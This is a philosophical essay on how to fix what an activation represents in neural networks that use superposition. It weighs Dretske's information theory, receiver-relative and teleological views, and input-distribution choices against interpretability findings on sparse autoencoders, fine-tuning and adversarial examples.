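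To find out whether later layers use the information an activation carries, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. *Signals that make a difference* argues for a similar distinction in Skyrms's signalling games. Skyrms's measure captures the information a signal carries about an act, but a signal can help explain its own origin only if it makes a difference to what the receiver does.

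On the receiver-relative view, the responses of the network's later layers fix the content, not those of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's latents are hypotheses about what the later layers use, and they can be wrong even if they reproduce the activation perfectly.

### Several readers of one activation

Many later neurons in a network may receive the same activation. In the one-neuron code, one of them might compute ReLU(h) and another ReLU(h + 0.89). At h = 0, the first neuron's output suits an input where neither variable is active, and the second's suits an input where both are. If the later layers fix the content, it is unclear which of these readings is the content of h = 0.

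Such a difference can also come from how heavily training penalizes each kind of error, even when the assumed frequencies are the same. At p = 0.3, the probability of "both" given h = 0 is about 0.16. A neuron that signals whether f₁ is active should output "no" if the two errors are equally bad. If missing an active f₁ is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should output "yes", since 10 × 0.16 is more than 0.84. Both neurons would be well adapted to the same inputs. Someone who sees only their responses cannot separate the effect of an assumed prior from the effect of these penalties.

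When a neuron has several roles that experiments can't easily separate, Rathkopf expects no single estimate of its information to be final. A defender of the view can go further and say that the activation has one content for each reader, just as the picture file carries one amount for the modem and another for the attacker. This is consistent but gives up the idea that an activation has a single content. The view then differs from the decoder-relative view only in that readers must be mechanisms inside the network, so nobody can add a new content by training another decoder.

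### Using a variable without reconstructing it

Shi and colleagues note that a later layer may use a variable without recovering its value accurately. Suppose f₁ makes a word more likely in the output and f₂ makes it less likely by the same amount. The next layer then needs only the difference f₁ − f₂, which is h. If h = 0, the two variables have no net effect on the word, whether neither is active or both are.

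This reader does not have to distinguish "neither" from "both", so it does not need the sparsity assumption as a prior. The content of h = 0 would be that the two variables have the same value, which is also its content on Dretske's strict definition.

The view can accommodate this example, but it is then less useful to researchers who want to know which individual variables an activation represents. If the later layers use only certain combinations of the variables, their behaviour may not determine what the activation represents about each variable separately.

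### Cao's doubts about small receivers

The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that parts of a brain are the right kind of receiver for content about the world. Hutto and Myin report in *Evolving Enactivism* that she considered candidates including single neurons and groups of neurons, and concluded that each could receive only "vanishingly little" content. At best, she thinks, a signal between neurons means something like "I'm active!" A receiver of meaningful signals should be able to act successfully on them and vary its response, and Cao finds both abilities in whole organisms.

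She compares a single neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any of them. The neuron responds to local regularities that evolution has coordinated with events outside, but has no access to those events. The comparison applies at least as well to a later layer of a language model, which receives a list of numbers and computes another list.

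One reply treats all the rest of the network as the receiver. Its output can depend on the wine activation in different ways in different passages, so its response is flexible. It is less clear whether it is competent in Cao's sense, because a language model's output is a prediction of text, and it is debatable whether the network gains anything from predicting correctly.

Rathkopf agrees with Cao that the signals of single neurons have no particular meaning, but he thinks their bit rates are significant because neurons that transmit more usable information allow the whole brain to do more with the meanings it processes. Hutto and Myin extend Cao's conclusion to all neural activity, and hold that brains are sensitive to what happens in the world without processing any content. If they are right, later layers could at most fix how much usable information an activation carries, and nothing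 in the network would fix what the activation means.

### Whether training gives later layers a function

Rathkopf's definition requires a receiver whose *function* is to exploit a correlation. He favours a theory that derives such functions from a trait's evolutionary history, and he thinks information must have some link to natural history to be objective. An artificial network has no evolutionary history, but many teleological theories also allow functions to come from other natural processes of selection, and some philosophers count trial-and-error learning as one.

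It is disputable whether training a network counts as selection. In natural selection, some variants leave more descendants than others. Most training methods instead keep a single set of weights and calculate a small change to each weight that should reduce the error. A defender can reply that the training history still provides the explanation the view needs. If a later layer responds to the wine activation as it does because that response reduced the error on passages about wine, the reduction explains why the response exists. Researchers can also record the inputs, loss and weights throughout training, so they can know far more about a network's history than anyone knows about the blowfly's ancestors.

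Some features of a trained network probably have no such explanation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described their network with three numbers and a list of which neurons belong to which variable. When they replaced that list with an artificial one, designed to minimize overlap between the sets of neurons, the simplified network worked just as well. So the assignment of particular neurons to particular variables may be accidental, even if the match between output and input weights is not.

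One could also drop functions and describe only what the later layers currently do. This is enough to calculate how many bits they can use, but not to count any response as an error. If a layer responds to a French recipe as if it were about wine, then on this description it just responds to both French recipes and text about wine.

If training does confer functions, it also provides a reason to prefer one real distribution over the others, contrary to the decoder-relative view. The later layers have the weights they do because of the inputs the network learned from. Their response to the wine activation would therefore keep its function in the French cookery library, even though every passage there that triggers it is a recipe.

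## Whether sparsity is a channel condition or background knowledge

Dretske holds that information is objective, but in his theory the information a signal carries depends on both the receiver's background knowledge (the k in his definition) and the channel conditions, which are the stable circumstances on which the signal depends. If sparsity is background knowledge, receivers that know different things can get different information from the same activation. If it is a channel condition, the activation carries the same information for every receiver as long as the inputs stay sparse, whether or not any receiver knows that they are sparse.

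### The knight and the occupied squares

In Dretske's chess example of background knowledge, a player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all but one of the other squares the knight could have moved to, she can work out where it is. Someone who receives the same signal without this knowledge learns only that the knight is not on that square.

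*Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* explains that the signal "A or B" does not make A certain, but it carries the information that A for someone who already knows that B is false. The wine activation likewise carries "wine, or a French recipe", so a receiver that knows the passage is not a French recipe gets the information that it mentions wine. A limit of one active variable would supply that knowledge, because a French recipe requires two active variables.

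For Dretske, nobody can know something false, so a mistaken assumption can't be part of the background knowledge k. Two receivers may get different amounts of information from the same signal, but their information can't conflict. Information is therefore much less relative for Dretske than on the decoder-relative view, which allows two decoders to give conflicting readings without either being wrong.

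### The voltmeter and its spring

The position of a voltmeter's pointer depends on the voltage, the stiffness of a spring and the resistance of the leads. Suppose the deflection is proportional to the voltage divided by the stiffness. If the spring has lost a tenth of its stiffness, 9 volts moves the pointer to the 10-volt mark. One reading therefore fits several combinations of voltage and stiffness, much as one activation fits several combinations of variables. The reading indicates the voltage only while the spring and the leads stay the same.

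Dretske treats channel conditions as fixed and assigns probability 0 to any change in them. Scarantino reports that, for a doorbell, Dretske counted the soundness of the wires and the absence of a button-pressing demon among these conditions. Dretske argues that no signal would carry any information if every imaginable fault counted as a possibility. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty, which would never be true if dust and molecules counted as contents. He admits an "arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to count as a channel condition.

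A person can learn from a signal without knowing that its channel conditions hold. For example, someone can learn the voltage from a working voltmeter without ever having thought about its spring.

### Whether sparsity resembles the spring

There is a good case for treating sparsity as a channel condition. How we read an activation depends on sparsity, much as how we read a voltmeter depends on its spring. How often a feature is active may change little while a network is in use, because people may keep writing about wine, for example, about as often as before. Many dense combinations of features, such as a passage that mentions several hundred unrelated subjects at once, also seem too far-fetched to worry about.

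But the spring is part of the instrument, whereas sparsity is a property of the inputs. The closest thing to a spring in a layer is the encoder W, which would still turn each combination into the same activation if the inputs became dense. Some of Dretske's channel conditions are outside the instrument, as the demon at the doorbell is, but the faults he excludes disturb the connection between the source and the signal. A dense input leaves that connection intact. It is a different state of the source, which is what the signal is supposed to carry information about.

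The number of active variables also changes from one input to the next, so it can't itself be a fixed condition. What may stay fixed is how often each variable is active. In the earlier example, where each of 1,000 variables is active independently with probability 0.005, fewer than one input in ten million has more than 20 active variables. But about 38% have more than five, and a little over 1% have more than ten. A limit of five cannot be a channel condition, because inputs break it all the time. A limit of 20 could be one if we may ignore such rare exceptions. (In real text, related subjects tend to occur together, so exceptions would probably be more common than this.)

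The stable fact is therefore a probability, and the limit comes from a decision about how small a probability to ignore.

### Whether training can supply background knowledge

Sparsity fits k better in one respect, because it narrows the range of possibilities at the source, as the player's knowledge of the occupied squares does. The obvious objection to treating sparsity as k is that a layer doesn't know anything.

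Dretske's critics made a related objection to his theory as a whole. He wanted to explain knowledge in terms of information, but he defined information partly in terms of what the receiver already knows (k). He replied that this knowledge came from earlier signals, to which the same definition applies, and that tracing it back eventually leads to information that depends on no prior knowledge of the source. Scarantino remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has spelled this out in detail.

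*Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* suggests how background knowledge might be counted as part of the signal, using a game in which a peanut lies under one of three shells. Finding the second shell empty shows that the peanut is under the third only if the first was also empty. We could say that the receiver already knew about the first shell, or we could count the two empty shells as a single signal spread over time, which shows where the peanut is without any mention of knowledge. The commentary treats smoke similarly. The signal that there is a fire can include both the smoke someone sees now and the earlier fires from which they learned what smoke indicates.

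A network's training inputs could serve as those earlier fires. The weights of later layers would then take the place of knowledge, because they are the lasting effect of an earlier part of the signal. This answers the objection that a layer knows nothing, but it doesn't provide the certainty Dretske requires. The two shells concern the same peanut, whereas the training passages are different from the one the network is now processing. They can show that dense combinations are rare, but not that the current passage doesn't produce one. If one input in a trillion were dense, a training set of a trillion inputs would still have a 37% chance of containing none.

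Training reduces a network's average error, which doesn't require the network to learn a strict limit on how many variables can be active at once. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, inputs with several active variables hardly affected the weights once such inputs were rare enough. Weights that suit sparse inputs therefore suggest that dense inputs were rare or had little effect on the training loss, but they don't show that dense inputs never occurred.

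Another activation in the same network would be more like the player's knowledge. If that activation carries the information that the passage is in English, the two together carry the information that it mentions wine. Both concern the same passage, and if we count them as one signal, we no longer need k. But this removes only one ambiguity, and it doesn't involve any assumption about sparsity.

Sparsity can be among Scarantino's background data. No receiver needs to have these data, so they raise no question about what a layer knows. The difficulty is then to say which background data are the right ones, since different data can reverse what a signal supports. Scarantino cites an example by I. J. Good with two possible worlds, each containing a million birds that aren't crows. The first world also has 100 crows, all black, and the second has 1,000 black crows and one white one. If a bird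 picked at random turns out to be a black crow, we are probably in the second world, because black crows are about ten times as common there. Relative to these data, seeing a black crow is evidence *against* the claim that all crows are black.

Sparsity may instead be a property of the source, rather than background knowledge or a channel condition. Dretske's account starts with a source that has various possible states, each with a probability. Rolling a fair die generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits because the die has six faces. This is true whether or not anyone knows the number of faces, and that number is not a property of the channel through which people learn the result. If a network's inputs never contain more than s active variables, this limit resembles the number of faces. Dense combinations then already have probability 0, so neither background knowledge nor a channel condition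 has to exclude them.

A sparsity limit that the inputs really obey seems to belong to the source. Sparsity that is only a statistical tendency belongs there too, but it leaves dense combinations with a small positive probability. Anyone who wants certainty from an ambiguous activation must then ignore those combinations, as Dretske ignores the possibility that springs fail.

### When an activation shows that the input was too dense

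Baumann (2006) writes in *Information, Closure, and Knowledge* that Dretske would say no signal can carry information about the reliability of its own channel. For example, a clock whose battery ran out at 6:30 looks the same at 6:30 the next day as a working clock does.

In many layers, an activation can carry information about whether the input was sparse, which would be impossible if sparsity were a channel condition. If the variables can take any real values and the limit s is smaller than the number of neurons m, the activations of sparse inputs all lie in finitely many subspaces of at most s dimensions, as in the earlier example with 100 neurons. An activation anywhere else must come from more than s active variables.

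Someone who knows W can try every set of s variables to see whether any reproduces the activation. If none does and there is no noise, the input must have exceeded the limit of s active variables. Unless this was already certain, the activation carries that information, even under Dretske's strict definition.

An activation can also carry the information that the input was sparse enough. Suppose that 99% of inputs have at most five of 1,000 variables active, while the other 1% have all of them active, with values drawn from a continuous distribution. In a layer with 100 neurons and random weights, an activation in one of the thin subspaces raises the probability that the input was sparse from 0.99 to 1. A dense input could produce the same activation, but the probability of this is 0, and Dretske's definition depends only on probability.

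Here the activation carries information about sparsity that we didn't have to assume, which counts against treating sparsity as a channel condition. A defender could reply that some instrument faults also show up in the readings, as when a pointer swings past the end of its scale. But treating sparsity as a channel condition gives every dense input probability 0, so an activation outside the subspaces also has probability 0. P(f | h) is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. To learn from such an activation that the input was dense, we have to stop treating sparsity as fixed.

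The test is useless in the one-neuron code h = f₁ − f₂. With a limit of one active variable, s equals m. The only input that breaks the limit has both variables active and gives h = 0, but so does the sparse input with neither active. A long record of activations would not help either, just as it could not distinguish p = 0.01 from p = 0.99.

A wider layer can have the same problem for particular combinations. A French recipe breaks a limit of one active variable, but its activation is identical to that of a passage about wine, which obeys the limit. When s is below m, a dense input with continuously distributed values is likely to be recognizable from its activation, but this is not guaranteed for every input.

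### How noise weakens the test

When there is noise, a reader has to accept a sparse list that only approximately matches the activation, and some dense inputs may also pass that test.

Suppose that 1,000 variables share 100 neurons and that the rows of W are perpendicular and equally long. If a dense input has independent Gaussian variables with equal variances, its activation is equally likely to point in any direction. A given set of five variables leaves an average of 95% of the activation's squared length unexplained. This share follows a beta distribution with parameters 47.5 and 2.5, so the probability that it is at most x is less than about 256x⁴⁷·⁵, which is below 10⁻²⁶ for x = 0.25. There are about 8.25 trillion sets of five variables, so the probability that any of them leaves a quarter or less unexplained is below one in ten trillion.

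A reader can therefore tolerate quite a lot of noise if the limit is five. The margin is much smaller for higher limits, because larger sets of variables fit more activations and there are more such sets. The table's second column again assumes that each variable is active independently with probability 0.005. The third column gives the unexplained share at which the calculation stops ruling out false matches for the Gaussian inputs.

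| Limit on active variables | Inputs that exceed the limit | Unexplained share at which the guarantee ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | about 48% |
| 20 | fewer than 1 in 10 million | about 5% |
| 50 | fewer than 1 in 10³² | about 0.01% |

The test may still work somewhat beyond these shares, since the calculation gives only an upper bound on the chance of a false match. But a limit high enough that inputs almost never exceed it leaves very little room for noise, and lowering it enough to leave plenty of room means that many inputs will exceed it.

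Small violations are also harder to detect than large ones. Suppose six equally strong variables are active and their directions are nearly perpendicular. A list of only five leaves about a sixth of the squared length unexplained. If noise often accounts for that much, the reader can't tell that a sixth variable was active, though its estimates of the other five may still be good.

Trying trillions of sets is also far beyond what a later layer could do in one step, so the test shows what information an activation carries, which may be more than any actual receiver uses. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is much easier to compute, but a large error could mean either that the input was too dense or that the autoencoder failed to find a sparse list that exists.

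### Jäger and Baumann on what a signal can rule out

Philosophers discussing scepticism have argued about a similar question, which concerns closure. Dretske's *The Case against Closure* describes closure as the principle that someone who knows P, and knows that P implies Q, needs no further evidence to know Q. Dretske rejects this principle, and thinks someone can know that an animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a cleverly painted mule.

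Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, argues that Dretske's own definition of information does not allow this. If a signal raises the probability of "zebra" to 1, it must also make the probability of "not a painted mule" 1, because no zebra is a painted mule. Jäger takes that probability to have been below 1 before the signal, since Dretske grants the sceptic that we can't be certain such hypotheses are false. Both parts of the definition then hold, so the signal carries the information that the animal is not a painted mule, which is the kind of information Dretske denied that signals carry.

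Baumann replies that the signal adds nothing, because the background information we use to interpret ordinary signals already entails that the sceptic's hypotheses are false. The probability that they are false was therefore 1 before the signal arrived. Being unable to *know* something doesn't lower its probability. Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about even numbers, may be unknowable, but we can't infer from this how probable it is.

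In a layer with superposition, either description can be correct. If a reader of the wine activation has already ruled out French recipes, the reader cannot learn from the activation that the passage isn't one, having already assumed it, as in Baumann's analysis. In the layer where 1% of inputs were dense, the activation raised the probability that the limit held from 0.99 to 1, so it carried that information, as in Jäger's analysis. Which description is correct depends on the encoder, the noise, and whether the reader initially gave dense inputs a positive probability, so no general principle about what signals can do settles it.

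Shackel (2006), in *Shutting Dretske's door*, finds two flaws in Jäger's argument but concludes that Dretske must still accept closure in some cases where he wants to deny it. Mattingly (2023), in *The Information-Theoretic Account of Knowledge, Closure and the KK Thesis*, argues that Dretske's account obeys closure, and that arguments against this rely on the idea that knowing something requires knowing that one knows it.

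Dretske rejects that idea, and Jäger explains that a signal can therefore inform someone of a fact without also informing them that it is a genuine source of information. Similarly, an activation could carry the information that a passage mentions wine without carrying the information that French recipes never occur. A later layer could then rely on sparsity without first testing for it.

### Who decides which alternatives are relevant

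On Dretske's strict definition, an activation's content depends on which combinations count as possible and hardly at all on their probabilities. His relevant alternatives are therefore the same as the admissible set, and whatever determines which combinations are relevant also determines the activation's content.

Dretske wants the facts to decide. *Tracking Theories of Knowledge* (Adams 2005) illustrates this with identical twins, Judy and Trudy, whom you can't tell apart. If Trudy lives in Irkutsk and would never leave, and you would never go there, then only Judy could look like that to you where you are, so you know it is Judy when you see her. If Trudy started to travel, you might no longer know, even though Judy looked the same.

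Some philosophers instead let relevance depend on the conversation, so that mentioning a possibility can make it relevant. As Jäger reports, Dretske objects that we could then take away someone's knowledge just by raising a question. The same objection applies to activations, since a researcher should not be able to change what information the activation carries just by thinking of French recipes.

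But even if the circumstances are objective, someone still has to say which of them matter. Adams describes this kind of problem for David Armstrong's theory of knowledge, which is similar to Dretske's. Suppose a man is about to hallucinate a sound whatever happens next, and what happens next is a real sound. His belief that there is a sound is true, but he does not know it. Yet if we describe him and his situation in enough detail, the description will guarantee that his belief is true. Armstrong answered that the description must fit a situation that could really occur again, though he was never fully happy with this restriction.

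The wine activation raises the same problem. It guarantees that the passage mentions wine if the relevant circumstances include that the passage is in English, but not if they include only that the network processes text from many sources. Armstrong's restriction rules out neither description, because English passages and mixed collections of text both recur.

Adams also discusses Alvin Goldman's example of Henry, who looks at a real barn but does not know it is one if there are fake barn fronts nearby that he couldn't tell from real barns. The example doesn't specify how near the fakes must be. Similarly, Dretske's theory does not settle whether, for the wine activation, French recipes must occur in the same document, among the same user's requests, or anywhere in the text that the network processes. So the information an activation carries still depends on a choice of circumstances, though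 no longer on a decoder's beliefs.

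## Which input distribution counts

A language model processes text from several distributions. Developers first train it on a very large and varied collection of text (pretraining), then usually train it further on a smaller collection chosen for a particular purpose (fine-tuning). After that, users supply the inputs, and a researcher who studies the model's activations collects another sample. All four distributions are real, so someone who holds the objective view has to choose one before saying what an activation means.

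### One activation in four collections of text

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general language model to be a kitchen assistant without changing how the model produces the wine activation. That activation still has two possible causes, wine alone or a French recipe without wine. The collections differ only in their share of recipes. In each one, 1% of passages mention wine, 5% are in French, and the three variables are independent.

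| Inputs | Share that are recipes | Probability of wine, given h |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 1% | 0.95 |
| Users' requests | 20% | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning text | 50% | 0.16 |
| A researcher's sample of news articles | 0% | 1 |

The activation probably indicates wine in the pretraining text and a French recipe in the fine-tuning text. Dretske's strict definition gives the same content, "wine, or a French recipe", for the first three rows. But even that definition gives different content for the researcher's sample if newspapers have a lasting reason not to print recipes.

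One could divide the inputs further by source, since pretraining text includes forums, manuals and cooking sites, or by time of day, since users may ask for more recipes before dinner than after it. Even within a passage, the number of active variables can depend on how far the model has read.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another. For example, a man's chance of living to eighty depends on whether we count him among fifty-year-olds, smokers or marathon runners. Alan Hájek has argued that the problem arises in some form under all the main interpretations of probability, not just the one that defines it as frequency. He suggests treating conditional probability as basic, so that a probability is always *given* a class.

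For an activation, this means writing P(f | h, D), where D is the collection the input comes from. The four probabilities in the table then no longer conflict, because each is conditioned on a different D. But the activation no longer has a single content, and we still don't know which D a theory of content should use.

Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help. That class contains only the passage the model is reading now, so every variable already has probability 0 or 1, and the activation couldn't carry any information about them.

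The choice is easier for someone who only wants to predict what the current input contains, because the right population is the one the input comes from. For the kitchen assistant, that is its users' requests. Someone who assumed the pretraining figure of 0.95 would be almost sure that certain passages mentioned wine, and would be wrong about more than half of them. But choosing a population for prediction doesn't settle whether the activation *misrepresents* a French recipe.

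### Millikan's domains and Shea's regions

Ruth Millikan addresses a similar problem for natural signs, such as tracks and clouds. On her account, a sign belongs to a local domain in which a correlation persists for a reason. Footprints can indicate quail in one wood even if pheasants leave identical footprints in another. If quail breed in the first wood and pheasants stay out of it, an animal that has learned the connection can keep relying on it there. The domain ends where that reason no longer applies, so its boundary isn't just an observer's choice.

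The kitchen assistant's requests could form such a domain, because people will keep asking it for recipes as long as the company sells it for that purpose. In those requests, the activation would mostly be a sign of French recipes, while in general text it would mostly be a sign of wine. Neither use would be an error, just as the footprints can be a sign of quail in one wood even though a pheasant makes them in the other. A sample that lacks French recipes only by chance would not count as a domain.

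Nicholas Shea requires that a signal raise the probability of a condition throughout a region for a single reason, which seems to count against mixed collections. The 0.95 figure for pretraining text could be an average over news sites, where the activation almost always means wine, and French cookery sites, where it almost never does. In that case, no single reason would explain the figure. But a collection that meets the requirement can contain a smaller one that also meets it, so Millikan's and Shea's conditions both rule out accidental classes but can leave more than one class.

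Shea counts such a correlation as content only if it explains how the system came to perform its task successfully, so the system's history matters.

### What a structure developed to carry

Dretske's account of belief also appeals to history. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, even if the mapmaker was mistaken, because the symbol's function is to carry that information. He thinks structures in the brain acquire such functions through learning, without anyone assigning them. A child who learns what birds are, from examples and corrections, develops an internal structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the same structure occurs again and misrepresents the airplane.

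On this account, fine-tuning need not change what the wine activation means. Suppose the later layers learned their response to it from pretraining passages about wine, and fine-tuning did not change that response. If a French recipe causes the activation in the kitchen assistant, that is still an error, as it would be in the French cookery library, even though French recipes are now the more common cause. Similarly, a kitchen smoke alarm still signals fire even if burnt toast usually sets it off. If fine-tuning instead taught the later layers to treat the activation as a sign of a recipe, its meaning would change. Training changes the weights in many small steps, so there may be no exact moment when the meaning changes.

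Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske has no principled way to separate the learning period from what comes after it. This is less of a problem for a network, whose weights usually stop changing on a known date, although each round of fine-tuning starts a new learning period.

A more serious difficulty is that 5% of the activation's occurrences in pretraining already came from French recipes. On Dretske's strict definition, it therefore never carried the information that a passage mentions wine, so it can't have developed to carry it. A graded version could say that the activation developed *mainly* because of passages about wine. But what a network learns also depends on which errors training penalises most. If training penalised mistakes on French recipes more than nineteen times as heavily as mistakes on passages about wine, then, other things being equal, the recipes would have had the larger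 influence.

The training examples alone do not determine the content either. Dretske asks why a child who has learned to recognise water hasn't instead learned to recognise oxygen atoms, since every sample of water contains them. He answers that one can test the child with rust or air, which also contain oxygen. The child's concept depends on which properties of the samples cause the response. If every passage about wine in a model's training data came from a single website, researchers could similarly test whether the model responds to wine or to that website's style. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore help show what a network learned, even though they can also cause it to make mistakes.

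### How training data shape the directions

An appeal to learning history is more convincing if a network's weights reflect its training data. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, sparser inputs led to more overlapping directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* examines inputs with the correlations of real text. Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. They then trained small networks to compress and reconstruct these records, which were lists of zeros and ones.

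The networks learned directions that reflected which words occur together. In a network with 1,000 neurons, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs more often near February and December than near August. The direction for "Christmas" aligned with the direction for "December", so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

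This differs from the usual picture of interference as noise that the decoder must remove. A very small example shows why interference can be useful. Suppose that two variables always have the same value in training, and that a linear network stores them in one neuron:

h = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

The network uses the same weights for the readout, so it estimates each variable as h/√2, or f₁/2 + f₂/2. This is exactly right on the training data, but half of each estimate is interference from the other variable. More generally, Prieto and colleagues show that if the variables are correlated strongly enough to lie in m dimensions, the best linear network reconstructs them perfectly, and the interference in the readout of variable i is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is proportional to the signal.

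Suppose the network now receives an input with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0. The activation is 0.71 and both estimates are 0.5. In training, that activation occurred when both variables were 0.5. If the training history fixes the content, the network has misrepresented the new input. If the new inputs form their own domain, in which only one variable is ever active, the same activation reliably indicates there that one of them is 1.

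The training distribution may also leave P(f | h) undefined for some activations. If the two variables were always both 0 or both 1 in training, h was always 0 or 1.41, never 0.71. A theory that relies only on training frequencies therefore assigns no content to an activation of 0.71, although the network still responds to it.

Prieto and colleagues found a similar dependence on context for the word "Beatles". Their network reconstructed it very poorly when it was the only word present, but reached an R² above 0.5 on ordinary text, where related words such as the band members' surnames help. The reconstruction was better than for the word alone in 81% of held-out samples containing "Beatles". They note that relying on related words in this way is less accurate when the correlations in the test data differ from those in the training data.

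The data alone don't determine the directions. Words with related meanings clustered clearly in a network with 200 neurons and less clearly in one with 800, but the clusters returned when training also penalised large weights. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise distinguishes interference that reflects structure in the data from incidental interference.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested how tightly correlations constrain the directions. They trained networks to store seven classes in two neurons, starting from different random weights, and compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of input. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the arrangement of directions varied greatly between networks. When each class was often active together with its neighbours in a fixed cycle, the arrangements were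 almost identical, apart from rotation. So with uncorrelated inputs, much of a network's geometry can depend on its random starting weights.

### Inputs designed to cause interference

If weights suit the combinations that occurred in training, other combinations should cause more errors. Researchers have tested this with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer though the right answer hasn't changed. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more vulnerable to them as the variables became sparser and superposition increased, but they hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

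Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could calculate the right answer after any change. The most effective small change alters each piece of evidence in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the readout directions of the target class and the original class. An attacker can therefore make the network choose the wrong class partly by changing the evidence for unrelated classes. A standard attack method that did not use this formula found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many neurons as classes, the directions did not overlap, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any strength they tried.

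Shared training statistics also affected whether an attack designed for one network worked on another. Such attacks worked 5% of the time when inputs were uncorrelated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when all the classes were correlated in a cycle. In image classifiers, the overlaps between classes predicted how attacks affected classes other than the original and the target. With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.89 for two neurons and 0.16 for ten neurons. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this vulnerability, since an attack can exploit any other weakness that is easier to reach.

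Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the effect in ResNet18, an image-recognition network. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and compared 100,000 ordinary images with 100,000 attacked ones. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 latents on average, and an image changed by a strong attack in many small steps activated 351. A weaker, one-step attack barely changed the number. This fits the idea that strong attacks push activations away from the sparse combinations that ordinary images produce. But because the attacked activations are unlike those of ordinary images, some of the 351 latents may not correspond to variables that the network stores.

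Gorton and Lewis also found that training toy networks to resist attacks reduces superposition. Autoencoders reconstructed the activations of resistant versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which they take as indirect evidence of less superposition there too. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found mixed results. They used the share of total activation that each autoencoder latent received to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to store its features without interference. After training against attacks, this number as much as doubled on some two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on some ten-class tasks.

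Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. Even within a ResNet18 that classified small images into ten categories, early layers lost up to half of their features while late layers gained up to four times as many. This contradicts the claim that resistance to attacks always requires less superposition. Gorton and Lewis's result may still be consistent with this finding, because their ResNet18 had a much harder task, with a thousand categories. Both studies use autoencoders to measure superposition in realistic networks, and Bereska and colleagues warn that the measure is biased if the autoencoder's training data don't match the inputs the network is processing.

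These experiments show that a readout suited to one set of combinations can fail on others. They don't show that the training distribution fixes the content, because the researchers defined errors without using that distribution. An attacked picture of a truck is still a picture of a truck, however common such pictures were in training. Likewise, in the task with known evidence, the right answer is the class with the most evidence, whatever the distribution.

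### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data

A sparse autoencoder adds another distribution, because researchers often train it on different data than they used to train the network. When the autoencoder fails on new inputs, the network may have processed them in an unfamiliar way, or the autoencoder's training data may have left out something the network represents.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs from outside a transformer's training distribution activate more autoencoder latents and are often harder to reconstruct than familiar ones. The autoencoders had 4,096 latents for activations of 512 numbers. The result could mean that unfamiliar inputs have more active variables, or that the autoencoder uses several poorly fitting latents in place of one it never learned.

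*SAeUron* (2025) trained an autoencoder on an image generator's activations for 25 artistic styles and left out another 25. It then used the autoencoder's latents to stop the generator from producing each style. This worked 99.76% of the time for the styles in the autoencoder's training data and 51% for the others. The generator was the same for both sets, which suggests that the autoencoder's training data caused much of the gap. The 51% success rate also shows that latents learned from some styles sometimes work for others.

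Other tests also show that information can be present when the usual methods don't detect it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined latents in the language model Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some worked well across several kinds of data, but the standard search for latents did not find them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares classifiers on a set of images with ten categories. A linear classifier using the original activations scored about 0.998 out of 1, while the best combinations of latents scored 0.897 for one type of autoencoder and 0.752 for another. The linear classifier made more use of labels, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

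Autoencoders sometimes do well on unfamiliar data. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers built on autoencoder latents generalised better to unfamiliar images than classifiers built on the original activations, except with a ResNet. Whether an autoencoder works on new data therefore depends on the model and the task.

Researchers who study fine-tuning sometimes deliberately keep the autoencoder fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes using autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma 3 1B before this fine-tuning to read fine-tuned versions of it. Because the autoencoder hasn't changed, any change in the latents must come from the model. This method is good at detecting new activations, but it can't detect a change in what an old activation indicates. In the kitchen assistant, the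 wine activation would produce the same latents even though the probability of wine given that activation fell from 0.95 in the pretraining text to 0.43 in use.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's existing capabilities and leaves its weights close to their earlier values. If so, many of a fine-tuned model's responses still get their form mainly from pretraining. Anyone who thinks a model's learning history determines what its activations represent would then have reason to choose the pretraining text over the fine-tuning text as the input distribution.

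### Different histories with the same weights

The evidence supports the view that the training distribution helps explain how a network uses its activations. The network represents the months in a circle because of how people write about months in the training data, not because of what an assistant's users write. This is a reason to base a theory of content on the training data rather than on a researcher's sample, which usually has no effect on the weights. But explaining why a response exists doesn't establish what it means, and experiments on the network can't establish that either.

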